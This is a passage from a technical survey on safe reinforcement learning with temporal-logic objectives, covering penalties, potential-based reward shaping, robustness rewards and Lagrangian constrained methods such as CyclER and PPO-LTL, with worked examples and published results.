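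*Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) also trained agents with no safety measure other than a penalty for violations, which it varied from 0 to 1. Larger penalties led to fewer violations. However, the paper compares learning speed between the fastest of these agents and agents trained with a safety filter, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty's size.

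## Reward shaping and what a penalty does to it

An agent that earns nothing until it completes a task needs other feedback along the way, and it can learn only what to avoid from a penalty. Reward shaping adds a reward during training, usually for progress. The finished policy is still judged by the original reward or the formula, so the added reward should speed up learning without changing which policy is best.

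A carelessly designed progress reward can change which policy is optimal. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and rewarded it for progress. The agent learned to ride in circles, collecting the progress reward repeatedly instead of reaching the goal. A year later, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a form of shaping that prevents this.

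### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

The method gives every state s a score Φ(s), its potential. On each step from s to s′, the agent receives an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over three steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Every intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so the sum telescopes, and after T steps the total is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the run never ends and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to 0, and every run from s₀ gets the same total, −Φ(s₀). Shaping therefore adds the same amount to every policy's value, which leaves their order unchanged. A bicycle that circles may earn extra reward on some steps, but over the whole run it earns no more extra reward than one that rides straight to the goal.

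Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other extra reward depending only on the current transition is safe in every environment, though some are safe in particular ones.

If an episode ends after T steps, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains, and it depends on the final state. The usual remedy is to set the potential of every final state to 0.

Bahrpeyma also describes Wiewiora's (2003) result that, in tabular Q-learning, shaping with a potential Φ has the same effect as starting each state's Q-values at Φ(s) instead of 0. This holds as long as the agent chooses actions only by comparing the values within a state. A potential is therefore a first guess about how good each state is, which experience later corrects.

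The potential may change during training, and the total still telescopes if each step uses the potential of s when the agent left it and the potential of s′ when the agent arrived there. Programs that reuse stored transitions can break this rule by updating a step's arrival potential but not its departure potential, so that the terms no longer cancel.

### A penalty written as a potential

Suppose a designer tries to write the penalty for a violation in this form, with a potential of −K in the sink and 0 everywhere else. Let γ = 0.9 and K = 10. Entering the sink then gives an extra reward of 0.9 × (−10) − 0 = −9. But the agent stays in the sink, and every later step gives 0.9 × (−10) − (−10) = +1. Discounted to the moment of entry, these repayments add up to

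0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9

The agent gets the whole penalty back. A larger K doesn't help, because it raises the charge and the repayments equally.

Such a potential can still serve as a temporary warning. In Wiewiora's terms, the agent starts by guessing that the sink is worth −10, so it avoids the sink at first. If it keeps acting after violations, its estimate rises to the true value, which is 0 under the plain 1-or-0 reward. From then on, the agent's only reason to avoid the sink is the acceptance reward it would lose there.

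If the episode ends at the violation, the agent never receives the later rewards that would offset the penalty of 9, so the penalty can change which policy is best. From start 2 in the earlier example, a large enough K makes the agent stay put. Setting the potential of the final state to 0 makes the theorem hold again, but the shaping reward for entering the sink is then 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so the penalty disappears. In general, a penalty that leaves the ranking of all policies unchanged adds up to zero.

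A time limit can leave the penalty only partly cancelled, without the designer noticing. If the agent carries on after a violation and training cuts the run off at step T, the part of the penalty that remains is Kγᵀ, discounted to the start of the run. With K = 10 and T = 100, that is about 0.0003 for γ = 0.9, which is practically no penalty, and 3.7 for γ = 0.99, which is substantial.

*Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* proves that nonzero final potentials are harmless when episodes have a fixed length and no discount, all runs that satisfy the formula end with the same potential, and all runs that fail share a lower one. The expected shaped return is then a constant plus a positive multiple of the satisfaction probability, so both rank policies in the same order.

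This suggests a different way to charge a penalty. In the earlier analysis, the distortion came from charging C for entering the hazard and nothing for failing to arrive. If every failed run costs C, whatever the reason, the expected return becomes

S − C(1 − S) = (1 + C)S − C

where S is the satisfaction probability. This gives the same ranking for every C ≥ 0, and the agent at start 2 no longer gains anything by staying put. The designer needs a deadline to decide when a run has failed to arrive, and has to give up the idea that falling down the stairs is worse than being late.

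### Distance to acceptance

For temporal-logic tasks, potentials and progress rewards usually come from the automaton. An automaton state scores higher when fewer or easier moves separate it from acceptance. This scoring helps most with tasks that have several stages. The automaton for the corridor formula has only one move to make, from q₀ to q₁, so rewarding automaton progress adds nothing to the reward for reaching the goal.

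Kwon, ElSayed-Aly and Feng (2024), in *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning*, measure the difficulty of a move by the fraction of all possible labels that would trigger it. The difficulty is 1 if half of them would and 2 if a quarter would. The distance d(q) of an automaton state q is the smallest total difficulty of any path from q to acceptance. A sink has no such path, so it gets a large fixed distance, the number of propositions times the number of automaton states.

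Their example is a grid in which an agent must collect an orange and a blue flag, in either order, and avoid a yellow one. The distance is 2 at the start, 1 with one flag, 0 with both and 15 in the sink. Their *progression* reward pays for each reduction in distance:

max{0, d(q) − d(q′)}

An increase costs nothing, so going from 2 to 15 by touching the yellow flag gives 0.

Kwon and colleagues compare three routes, with γ = 0.9, no randomness and a limit of 25 steps. The first takes 10 steps to the blue flag and then runs out of time. The second takes 16 steps to the orange flag and 4 more to the blue one, which completes the task. The third goes straight to the yellow flag in 5 steps, which ends the episode. The last row adds a potential-based reward to their comparison. Its potential is 1 while the agent holds one flag and 0 otherwise, and it gives 1 for completing the task.

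| Reward | Blue flag only | Both flags | Yellow flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progression | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Hybrid | −1.15 | −1.33 | −0.69 |
| Adaptive progression, one update | 0.39 | 13.85 | 0 |
| Adaptive hybrid, one update | −0.52 | 12.97 | −0.35 |
| Potential-based | 0 | 0.14 | 0 |

With the progression reward, the half-finished route earns the most, because the blue flag is close and the agent keeps the reward for reaching it even if it never finds the other flag. The potential-based reward subtracts that amount when the episode ends, so the agent gains only by completing the task.

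The *hybrid* reward adds a small penalty for every step without progress, proportional to the remaining distance. Under this reward, walking into the yellow flag is the best of the three routes, because it stops the penalties after four steps. The Pac-Man agent had the same reason to run into the ghost.

Any penalty above about 0.71 for the yellow flag makes the route that incurs it worse than collecting the blue flag alone. But collecting the blue flag alone still earns more than collecting both flags, whatever the penalty, so the agent would stop violating the formula but leave the task unfinished.

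### Raising the reward for unfinished stages

Kwon and colleagues solve this by adjusting the distances during training. Every N episodes, the program checks how often the agent completes the task. If the rate is too low, it adds a large number θ to the distance of every automaton state that is at least as far from acceptance as the closest state the current policy reaches. In the example, the agent has learned to collect only the blue flag, and θ is 100. The distance with one flag rises from 1 to 101 and the distance at the start from 2 to 102, while acceptance stays at 0. The second flag is now worth 101, and completing the task becomes by far the best route under both adaptive rewards.

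They prove that after some number of updates, a policy that maximises the adaptive reward also makes the best possible progress. Progress is measured by how close to acceptance the policy ever gets in the automaton. In a random environment, a policy that completes the task once in a hundred runs counts as making full progress, so the theorem does not guarantee a high probability of satisfying the formula.

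The larger rewards also make a fixed penalty less effective. At start 1 in the earlier example, with a risk of 0.01 on the shortcut and γ = 0.95, the agent took the safe route only if C was above 48. That threshold is proportional to the reward for arriving, so raising the reward from 1 to 101 raises the threshold to about 4,800. The automaton distance doesn't reflect where the hazards are, so a larger reward for reaching the next stage gives the agent more incentive to take the fastest route there, even if it passes a stairwell.

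Potentials based on distance in space have a similar effect on learning. Suppose a robot is six cells from its goal in a straight line, a hazard lies in the third cell ahead, and the potential is minus the distance to the goal. With γ = 0.99, the first step forward earns a shaping reward of 0.99 × (−5) + 6 = 1.05, and a step back to go around the hazard earns 0.99 × (−7) + 6 = −0.93. The potential doesn't change the best policy, but early in training it draws the robot towards the hazard, and the robot has to run into it, perhaps many times, before learning to go around.

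Kwon and colleagues tested their adaptive rewards in an office grid, a taxi grid, a box of floating coloured balls and a simulated half-cheetah, with 10 runs per method. Each environment had a deterministic version, a noisy one and one in which part of the task was impossible. They compared against three reward-machine algorithms, all with potential-based shaping. The adaptive rewards generally led to good policies sooner, and in most deterministic environments the agents completed the task every time.

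The adaptive agent's advantage was clearest where the task was impossible to complete and the agent had to get as far as it could. Kwon and colleagues explain that the baselines failed to learn effectively there because their potentials gave the same value to completing a sub-goal and to hitting an obstacle. But two of the baselines did better in the noisy office, where the adaptive agent may have settled for a nearby coffee machine that made the rest of its route longer. The paper reports only completion rate and return, so we can't tell how many of the failures were violations.

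### How much shaping speeds up learning

*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* measures the effect of shaping alone on a task with three goals in a fixed order. Its rewards for intermediate progress are derived from a potential. With shaping, the agent learned the task in 75 episodes. Without it, the agent satisfied the formula only 5.67 per cent of the time after 75 episodes and needed 175 to reach a similar level. The task has no "never" part, so the result concerns only progress.

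*Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* tests reward shaping on a task with safety constraints. In a 9 × 9 grid, an agent must visit several colours in order, never hit a wall, and avoid touching a bomb right after a streak of three contacts. Q-learning with a reward only for satisfying the formula failed in all 28 runs, even with two million episodes. With shaping based on the distance to acceptance, it succeeded in all 28, within 3,000 episodes. In a larger grid with a moving enemy, it succeeded in none of 11 runs without shaping and in all 11 with it. The grids are small and the learning is tabular, but the difference is too large to be luck. It also fits the theory, since both rewards have the same best policies and differ only in how easily the agent finds them.

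### Robustness values as rewards

Counting automaton moves gives no credit for getting closer to the next one. Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, instead use a robustness value, a number that measures by how much a run satisfies or violates the formula. Their logic, truncated linear temporal logic (TLTL), applies to finite runs and builds formulas from statements such as "the distance to the goal is below 0.2". The score follows from a few rules:

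- The statement f(s) < c scores c − f(s).
- "And" takes the smaller of two scores, and "or" the larger.
- "Eventually" takes the largest score over time, and "always" the smallest.

A positive score means that the run satisfies the formula, and a negative one that it violates it.

In one task, a simulated arm with three joints must reach and stay within 0.2 of a goal without touching either of two round obstacles. The score is the smaller of two numbers, one for the goal and one for the obstacles. The obstacle number is the arm's smallest clearance during the run.

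For comparison, Li and colleagues trained the arm with a hand-written reward of 5 for each step near the goal and −2 for each step inside an obstacle. Ignoring discounting, an arm that cuts through an obstacle for three steps to arrive two steps earlier loses 6 but gains 10 from the extra steps near the goal. The robustness value rules out this trade, because a run that enters an obstacle scores below zero however long the arm then stays at the goal. They report that agents learned faster and reached higher robustness with robustness rewards than with hand-written ones, though the second comparison favours the agents trained on that measure. They also taught a real robot to place a slice of toast.

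The drawback is that one moment determines the score. Suppose the arm stops 1.0 away from the goal, so that the goal part scores −0.8. The whole run then scores −0.8 whether the arm went 0.5 deep into an obstacle on the way or stayed clear of both obstacles. Early in training, when the arm rarely gets near the goal, the score may therefore contain no information about safety. Later, the safety part can determine the score instead. If the arm grazes an obstacle by 0.05 on step 10 of 200, nothing it does in the remaining 190 steps can raise the score above −0.05. Li and colleagues can also compute the score only at the end of a run, so the agent has to work out which step was responsible for it.

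*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* computes a similar score from 0 to 1 on every step by storing the running minima and maxima. It treats safety formulas separately. Once a run violates one, the monitor gives a fixed reward ζ ≤ 0 on every remaining step and blocks the rewards for all other formulas. With ζ = −1 and γ = 0.9, the discounted penalties add up to −10 if the run continues for ever. Potential-based shaping would offset the penalty on those later steps, but this rule keeps applying it.

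The experiments compare graded scores with true-or-false ones in 12 environments, using the average degree of task completion during training. Graded scores helped most where the agent could improve steadily towards its goal and least where something blocked its way. They raised completion from 5 to 95 per cent on Acrobot, where the agent must swing up a jointed pendulum, and from 45 to 72 per cent on a simpler pendulum. In each of the three environments designed to test safety, the gain was below two percentage points, and on the Frozen Lake grid graded scores did slightly worse, at 59 against 62 per cent. True-or-false signals were often simpler to use in small grids, because straight-line distances ignore obstacles and encourage the agent to explore in the wrong places.

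### When the score can no longer recover

In *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning*, Krsmanović and Finkbeiner (2026) address both weaknesses of robustness rewards. A temporal behavior tree has small formulas at its leaves and combines them with nodes such as "do this, then that" or "satisfy at least two of these". The potential Φ_t is the robustness value of the run so far, and the main reward is its change from one step to the next, multiplied by a constant. Because they don't set the final potential to 0, the final robustness value remains in the return when the changes are summed, and that value is the objective.

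For a safety leaf, however, the running score is a minimum over time, so after a violation it can fall further but never rise. If it is the lowest score in the tree, the change is 0 on every later step unless the agent violates the constraint more deeply, so the agent gets no signal to leave the forbidden area. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner therefore add a penalty on every step the agent is in violation, equal to a weight β times the depth of the violation. To deal with masking, they can also add a reward for progress in each branch, so that an improvement counts even if another branch has the lower score. They turn this reward off for tasks with a safety branch.

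The experiments used 20 runs per setting, each with two million training steps. In PointNav, an agent steers a point across a plane to a target while avoiding round hazards, and an episode continues after a violation. The full method satisfied the formula in 64 per cent of test episodes, but in none without the safety penalty. An existing method with robustness rewards also scored 0, and a reward based on a Büchi automaton reached 14 per cent.

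In the other environment, a grid with obstacles, removing the safety penalty changed nothing. A collision there ends the episode before the run can violate the safety formula, so the penalty never applied.

The penalty alone was not enough. The full method also trains in stages, starting with the separate parts of the formula and combining them later. With the penalty but without the stages, the success rate in PointNav was 37 per cent. Results varied widely between runs. Eight of the 20 agents succeeded at least 90 per cent of the time, and two never succeeded. Among the 12 agents below 90 per cent, the most common weakness was avoiding the hazard.

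Krsmanović and Finkbeiner also varied the weight of the penalty, β. The success rate was 20 per cent for β = 0.1, 64 per cent for 0.5 and 72 per cent for 1.0, although the last two are within each other's margin of error. Because only the weight changed, this is close to the direct test of penalty size sought in the previous section. But they measured success after a fixed amount of training, not how long the agent took to learn, and they did not test penalties large enough to do harm.

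The discount inside the potential made an even larger difference. The main experiments don't discount the potential, so an agent whose score stays the same gets no extra reward. With a discount of 0.995, the same as in the learning algorithm, the theory fits the training more closely, but the success rate in PointNav fell to 0. The repayment effect may have contributed. With the experiments' scaling factor of 5, an agent whose score stays at −3 receives an extra reward of 5 × (0.995 × (−3) + 3) = 0.075 on every step without doing anything useful.

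Even when training succeeds, the policy with the highest expected robustness may not be the one most likely to satisfy the formula. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner prove that maximising expected robustness also maximises satisfaction probability in deterministic environments where success is possible, but they warn that it may not in random ones. Suppose one policy always satisfies the formula by a margin of 0.1, while another satisfies it by a margin of 1 in 80 per cent of runs and violates it by 0.1 in the rest. The second policy has a higher average robustness, 0.78 compared with 0.1, although it fails in one run out of five.

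### Whether the clause mattered

A policy may satisfy a safety clause for reasons unrelated to the reward for it. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* checks for this in each successful run by replacing the relevant part of the formula with "true" or "false", whichever makes the formula harder to satisfy. If the run still satisfies the changed formula, its success did not depend on that part.

One of its tests uses an office grid where the agent must deliver coffee and mail without stepping on decorations. The map has a route that avoids the decorations without taking extra steps. Agents avoided them whether they trained on the ordinary task reward, on a reward for satisfying the formula, or on that reward with shaping, so a penalty for stepping on decorations would have looked perfectly effective in this test.

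In a version of Frozen Lake, the agent must reach a goal, avoid holes, and visit a reset cell if it ever enters an activation cell. Paths through both cells are as short as paths that avoid the activation cell and so never trigger the reset rule. Over 50 runs per method, agents with the sparse reward avoided the activation cell more often than comparable agents did, by 24 percentage points on average. Agents with shaping avoided it less often, by 17 points. Shaping leaves the set of best policies unchanged, but it can influence which of them the agent learns.

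Weakening or removing a clause, training again and comparing the policies may not show whether the clause influenced training. Any policy that is certain to satisfy the full formula is also certain to satisfy the weaker one, so it is optimal under both objectives, with or without this kind of shaping. A difference between the two trained agents may therefore only reflect which of several equally good policies each one found. Many clauses also fail simpler syntactic checks, for example because weakening them turns the whole formula into "true". Of the 4,526 parts to test in 173 published specifications, only 631 passed these checks.

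A valid comparison needs objectives that no single policy can satisfy together. In Frozen Lake, 50 agents had to visit the activation cell and another 50 had to avoid it. Both groups could earn the same ordinary task return. Every agent learned its objective, and the two groups spent their time in clearly different parts of the grid.

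## Giving the constraint its own cost and an adjustable weight

With a penalty, the designer has to decide how much task reward one violation is worth. In a constrained MDP, the designer decides how much violation to tolerate. The environment gives a second signal, the cost c(s, a), beside the reward r(s, a), and the cost has a limit d. If J_R(π) is the expected total reward under a policy π and J_C(π) the expected total cost, the problem is to

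maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (2025) points out that every temporal-logic constraint combines a safety part with a liveness part, so the obvious arrangement is to put the safety part in the cost and the liveness part in the reward. For φ, the agent earns 1 on reaching the goal and incurs a cost of 1 on the step that takes the automaton into its sink state. A run can enter the sink only once, so without discounting, the expected cost is the probability of a violation. Setting d = 0.05 then allows one run in 20 to touch the hazard.

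Most algorithms for this problem work with its Lagrangian,

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

where the Lagrange multiplier λ is a weight that is never negative. For a fixed λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so the policy that maximises L also maximises J_R − λJ_C. That is the penalised reward of the earlier sections, with λ in place of C. The new element is that the training program changes λ as it goes.

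### One update

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a typical version of the update. The agent runs its current policy for a batch of steps, and the program records rewards and costs separately. From these it estimates two numbers for each action: A_r, by how much the action improved on the expected reward, and A_c, by how much it exceeded the expected cost. It then makes actions with a high value of

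A_r − λA_c

more likely. Finally, it compares the measured average cost Ĵ_C with the limit and adjusts the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(Ĵ_C − d))

Here α is a step size. A cost above the limit raises λ, and a cost below it lowers λ, though never below 0.

From start 2 in the earlier example, the only route succeeds with probability 0.9 and ends in the hazard with probability 0.1, while staying put earns 0. Suppose there is no discounting, the limit is 0.05, α = 1, and λ starts at 0. While the agent sets out, its cost is 0.05 above the limit, so λ rises by 0.05 per update. Setting out is worth 0.9 − 0.1λ, which reaches 0 at λ = 9, after 180 updates. Once λ passes 9, the agent stays put, its cost drops to 0, and λ falls until the agent sets out again.

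From then on the two policies alternate. Their average risk is 0.05, as the designer wanted, but each policy has a risk of either 0.1 or 0, and training ends with one or the other. A neural network changes its behaviour gradually, so in practice the swings are slower and can be larger. A smaller α makes the swings gentler but delays the first correction. With α = 0.01, λ would need 18,000 updates to reach 9.

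### A limit in place of a price

The designer in this example did not have to know the number 9. If the route's risk were only 0.02, the agent would meet the limit from the beginning, λ would stay at 0, and the agent would go. With a fixed penalty of 50, chosen out of caution, the same route would be worth 0.98 − 0.02 × 50 = −0.02, and the agent would always stay at home.

Separate estimates also help learning. If the penalty is part of the reward, raising it from 5 to 6 makes every value the critic has learned out of date. With a separate cost critic, the program only multiplies the same cost estimates by a different λ.

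At any given moment, the policy still learns from a penalised signal. If λ has reached 480, each violation disturbs the update as much as a fixed penalty of 480 would. If the agent has not yet violated the constraint, the measured cost is 0, so λ does not rise. Because λ is a single number, it also has the same problem with two starting points that C had.

Let the agent begin at start 1 or start 2 equally often, with γ = 0.95 for the reward, an undiscounted cost, and a risk of 0.01 on the shortcut from start 1. The policy most likely to satisfy the formula takes the safe route from start 1 and always sets out from start 2, which gives an average risk of exactly 0.05. But under a limit of 0.05, the policy with the highest return always takes the shortcut from start 1, which saves 15 steps at little risk, and uses the rest of the allowed risk by setting out from start 2 nine times in ten. Its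 average return is 0.70, against 0.53 for the first policy, while its satisfaction probability is 0.90 against 0.95. The limit applies only to the average risk, so the agent takes risks where they increase the return most.

The designer can prevent this by giving each hazard its own cost, limit and multiplier. A limit of 0 at start 1 and 0.1 at start 2 would produce the right behaviour. But to choose those limits, the designer has to know that the first risk is avoidable and the second is not.

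### Making the whole formula the constraint

Shah and colleagues set the limit at the best that any policy can achieve, so they don't have to choose one. Among the policies most likely to satisfy the formula, they look for the one with the most task reward. In robot motion planning, for instance, the formula can specify which waypoints to reach and which obstacles to avoid, and the reward can favour low energy use.

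They measure satisfaction by a value V_π, the expected total of the 1-or-0 acceptance reward under eventual discounting. The constraint is V_π = V_max, where V_max is the highest value that any policy reaches. Since V_max is a constant, it drops out of the Lagrangian, and the objective becomes

R_π + λV_π

where R_π is the ordinary discounted return on the task reward. The sign in front of λ is positive because V_π measures success, not violation.

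As when every failed run carried the same penalty, a large weight λ is less dangerous here than a large C, because the agent loses λV_π whether it never arrives or falls into the hazard. A large λ therefore makes the agent set out at start 2 and take the safe route at start 1.

A fixed λ is enough if it is large enough, and Shah and colleagues prove how large. Let ε be the gap between V_max and the highest value V_π of any policy that falls short of it. Then every

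λ > (R_max − R_min) / (ε(1 − γ))

guarantees that a policy maximising the combined objective also attains V_max. A policy that falls short loses more than λε on the formula. The most it can gain on the task is the difference between earning R_max and earning R_min on every step for ever, which is (R_max − R_min)/(1 − γ). With a reward range of 1, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the threshold is 1,000.

The expression has the same form as the Minmax penalty of Nangue Tasse and colleagues, (R_max − R_min) · D/κ, with the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) replacing the longest expected run D and the gap ε replacing the controllability κ. It also has the same weakness, because the gap depends on the transition probabilities, which are unknown before training. The gap shrinks when a wrong policy fails only rarely. With ε = 0.001 instead of 0.1, the threshold rises to 100,000.

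There may be no gap. One always exists if the learner can choose between only finitely many policies, but a neural network that outputs probabilities can usually come arbitrarily close to the best policy without reaching it. Shah and colleagues explain that training with a growing λ would then keep improving V_π regardless of the effect on the task reward. They did not see this cause trouble in practice, and they note that the gap is a sufficient condition, not a necessary one. In their experiments they tune λ, for example by raising it until the agent satisfies the formula often enough.

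### Credit for part of a cycle

A correct weight does not help if the agent never receives the reward that the weight multiplies. In FlatWorld, the earlier example where the agent must patrol between red, yellow and green regions and avoid a blue one, λV_π is 0 for every λ until the agent has completed a round. The purple regions, however, give task reward from the start.

Shah and colleagues propose Cycle Experience Replay (CyclER), which rewards progress through the automaton. Before training, a search lists every minimal route from the initial automaton state to an accepting state, and every minimal cycle from one accepting state to the next. After each episode, a route or cycle with k transitions scores 1/k for each transition that the run completed, and the program keeps the one with the highest total.

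In their example, the agent visits red and then green before the episode ends. The automaton has three routes to acceptance. One requires all three colours at once, so the run gets no reward on it. Another requires red and then yellow and green together, which gives 1/2 for the visit to red. The last requires red, green and yellow in turn, and gives 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. CyclER uses the last route. The routes that require two or more colours at once are impossible because the regions do not overlap. The user doesn't have to specify this, because runs make no progress along those routes.

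Each transition gives a reward only once between visits to an accepting state, so an agent cannot collect reward forever by repeating a loop. The agent must observe which transitions it has already used so that the reward still depends only on its current state.

For the safety part of a formula, CyclER adds little to what the acceptance reward already did. A run that visits red and green and then enters blue keeps its reward of 2/3 and loses only the chance of more. On the corridor formula, the plain method adds nothing because acceptance takes only one transition.

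For harder environments, Shah and colleagues combine CyclER with robustness values, so the agent earns reward for getting closer to the next transition as well as for making it. A robustness value for the whole formula would be a poor substitute in a patrol task. They point out that a run that visits red and green safely can score lower than a run that visits nothing and barely enters the blue region, and that completing the round twice scores no better than completing it once.

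Their proof that CyclER still leads to a near-optimal satisfaction probability assumes a limit M on how late a failing run can visit an accepting state. The required discount factor depends on M, and is about 0.999 for M = 100 and an error of 0.1. A robot that has reached its goal but has a small risk of falling at every later step breaks the assumption, because there is no limit on how late it may fall.

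### What happened when the agents also had a task reward

The experiments cover FlatWorld and two simulated robot environments, Zones and Buttons. In Zones, a robot must keep visiting four coloured areas. In Buttons, it must keep pressing two particular buttons while avoiding moving obstacles. All methods use the same learning algorithm, and Shah and colleagues tuned λ separately for each.

The main comparison is with LCER, which uses the unshaped acceptance reward with eventual discounting. LCER also gets extra training data from each run by working out what would have happened if the automaton had been in other states. In the two robot environments, they also tested the TLTL reward of Li and colleagues and the later BHNR reward, both based on robustness values. The table gives the average number of visits to an accepting state per run, with the average task reward in brackets.

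| Method | FlatWorld | Zones | Buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyclER | 2.0 (45) | 1.8 (−28) | 2.6 (30) |
| LCER | 0.0 (103) | 0.0 (−4) | 0.0 (119) |
| LCER, formula only | 0.8 (31) | 0.0 (−3) | 0.6 (13) |
| TLTL | – | 0.0 (−4) | 0.0 (10) |
| BHNR | – | 0.0 (−1) | 0.0 (36) |

In FlatWorld, the unshaped learner made 0.8 visits when it trained on the formula alone. When it also received task reward, it made no visits and earned more than twice as much task reward as CyclER. The agents found clusters of purple regions and stayed there. TLTL and BHNR agents learned to raise their own robustness rewards, but those rewards were only weakly related to completing the task.

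The failure is due partly to sparse feedback and partly to distraction by the task reward. Even without task reward, the unshaped learner never succeeded in Zones and averaged less than one visit elsewhere. In a simpler FlatWorld task with no task reward, CyclER also learned faster than LCER and reached a higher level of performance.

When λ gives the formula a large weight, anything the designer leaves in the task reward becomes secondary, so a "never" left there may be violated. In Zones, the formula has no safety part, and the hazards appear only as small negative task rewards. CyclER completed the formula but ended with a task reward of −28, far below every other method, most likely because its robot crossed hazards on its way between the coloured areas.

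Shah and colleagues also varied λ for CyclER in FlatWorld:

| λ | Accepting visits | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0 | 63 |
| 200 | 0.0 | 70 |
| 300 | 2.0 | 37 |
| 400 | 2.1 | 34 |

As the weight rises from 200 to 300, the agent switches from ignoring the formula to completing it twice per run. Larger weights change little, which agrees with the theorem that every weight above the threshold leads to the same best policies. A designer who tried 100 and then 200 would have seen no sign of getting closer to a weight that works. The results measure completed rounds, not how often an agent entered the blue region afterwards, so they support CyclER more as a way to stop agents from ignoring the formula than as a safety method.

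### Other ways to stop the task reward from winning

Ikemoto and Ushio (2022), in *Deep reinforcement learning under signal temporal logic constraints using Lagrangian relaxation*, address the same distraction by training in two phases. The agent first learns to satisfy the formula with no task reward. Once it has gathered many successful runs, they add the task reward and use a Lagrange multiplier to adjust the balance between the task and the constraint. They reason that an agent given both objectives from the start may put the task first and never collect the experience it needs to learn the constraint.

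The formulas are in signal temporal logic, which has time limits, such as "at every moment from 0 to 10, visit each of two regions within the next three steps". The agent remembers a window of its last few states, long enough to check the inner part of the formula, instead of using an automaton. For an "always" formula, the constraint reward is −exp(−β) if the window satisfies the inner part and −1 if it does not. With a large β, this is close to a penalty of 1 for every window that fails and none otherwise. Training on the formula first can help only if the formula's own reward is dense enough to learn from. LCER's results without task reward show that an acceptance reward is often too sparse.

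*Adaptive Critic Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Constraint* (Xu, 2026) adjusts the critic's values, whereas ordinary shaping adds a bonus to the reward. The method splits the constraint into stages and finds the key states for completing each one. It then raises the critic's values for those states by taking a maximum. In effect, each key state has a minimum value that doesn't fall when there is little task reward nearby.

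These values must again be balanced, and Xu adjusts them during training with a rule inspired by PID control, the standard feedback method in thermostats and cruise controls. Like one part of a PID controller, the usual update of λ adds up past excesses over the limit. A full PID controller also responds to the size of the present error and how fast it is changing, which can damp swings like those of the agent at start 2. Xu proves that the method converges in random environments and reports that it substantially outperforms existing reward-shaping methods in both how efficiently agents learn to satisfy the constraint and how much task reward they earn.

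### A separate cost for each rule

Zhang and colleagues' method, PPO-LTL, adds the multipliers to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that keeps each change to the policy small. PPO-LTL compiles each rule, such as "never collide" or "stop at a red light until it turns green", into its own automaton, which monitors the agent during training and emits a cost, with a weight set in advance, whenever the agent breaks the rule. For a rule of the form "eventually reach the goal", the cost continues until the agent gets there. If a crash ends the episode, this continuing cost could give the agent the same reason to crash that the step penalties gave the Pac-Man agent.

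Zhang and colleagues prove that the updates approach a neighbourhood of a stationary point, where neither the policy nor λ has a direction to improve in. Their bound includes terms that do not shrink with more training, and it does not guarantee that the final policy meets the cost limit.

They tested a strict version with a cost limit of 0.02 and a relaxed version with a limit of 0.1 in the driving simulator CARLA, with three training runs per method. In the table, PPO-Lagrangian is the same kind of algorithm with an ordinary cost and no temporal rules. The last row is one of their control experiments, in which the only rule was to avoid collisions and the limit was loose.

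| Method | Collision rate | Share of route completed |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.26 ± 0.12 | 0.01 ± 0.01 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.23 ± 0.09 | 0.08 ± 0.05 |
| PPO-LTL, strict | 0.14 ± 0.11 | 0.08 ± 0.11 |
| PPO-LTL, relaxed | 0.17 ± 0.15 | 0.24 ± 0.04 |
| Collision rule only, loose | 0.19 ± 0.08 | 0.27 ± 0.30 |

The evidence is too weak to support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that PPO-LTL consistently reduces violations. The strict version's collision rate is 45 per cent lower than plain PPO's, but with three runs each, the difference is about as large as the spread between runs. Their results also list 154 collisions for the strict version and 8 for plain PPO, even though the strict version's episodes were much shorter, at 703 steps against 4,030. The relaxed version completed clearly more of the route than plain PPO. But the control experiment with a single collision rule did as well on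 average, with very uneven results, so the improvement may not come from the temporal rules.

The multipliers had little effect. In the strict version, the average cost ended at 0.25, more than ten times the limit, but λ had reached only 0.03. Such a large excess should have kept raising λ, so training probably stopped long before the multiplier could take effect. The relaxed version met its limit, with a cost of 0.08 and λ at 0.00.

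The results in a version of Zones are similar. Plain PPO had the lowest rate of hitting walls, 3.7 per cent, compared with 4.3 and 4.7 per cent for the two versions of PPO-LTL, whose multipliers stayed below 0.005. PPO-Lagrangian earned the highest reward, but Zhang and colleagues call that reward deceptive because the agents ignored the temporal rules and accumulated a cost of 57. The objection is fair, but the comparison doesn't include PPO-LTL's cost. The clearest practical finding is that the monitors add little training time, about 4 per cent in Zones and 1 per cent in CARLA.

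### When the best policy has to toss a coin

PPO-LTL may just have needed more training. Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with ω-Regular Objectives and Constraints*, describe a difficulty that more training would not remove. Their problem is to maximise the probability of fulfilling one formula, subject to a minimum probability of fulfilling another.

In their first example, the agent makes a single choice. Action a is always safe and reaches the target with probability 0.5. Action b enters an unsafe state with probability 0.4 and reaches the target with probability 0.6. The single formula "reach the target and never be unsafe" favours b, which raises the probability of success by 0.1 but lowers the probability of staying safe by 0.4. Wagner and colleagues consider a much safer agent more sensible, and require it to stay safe with probability at least 0.9.

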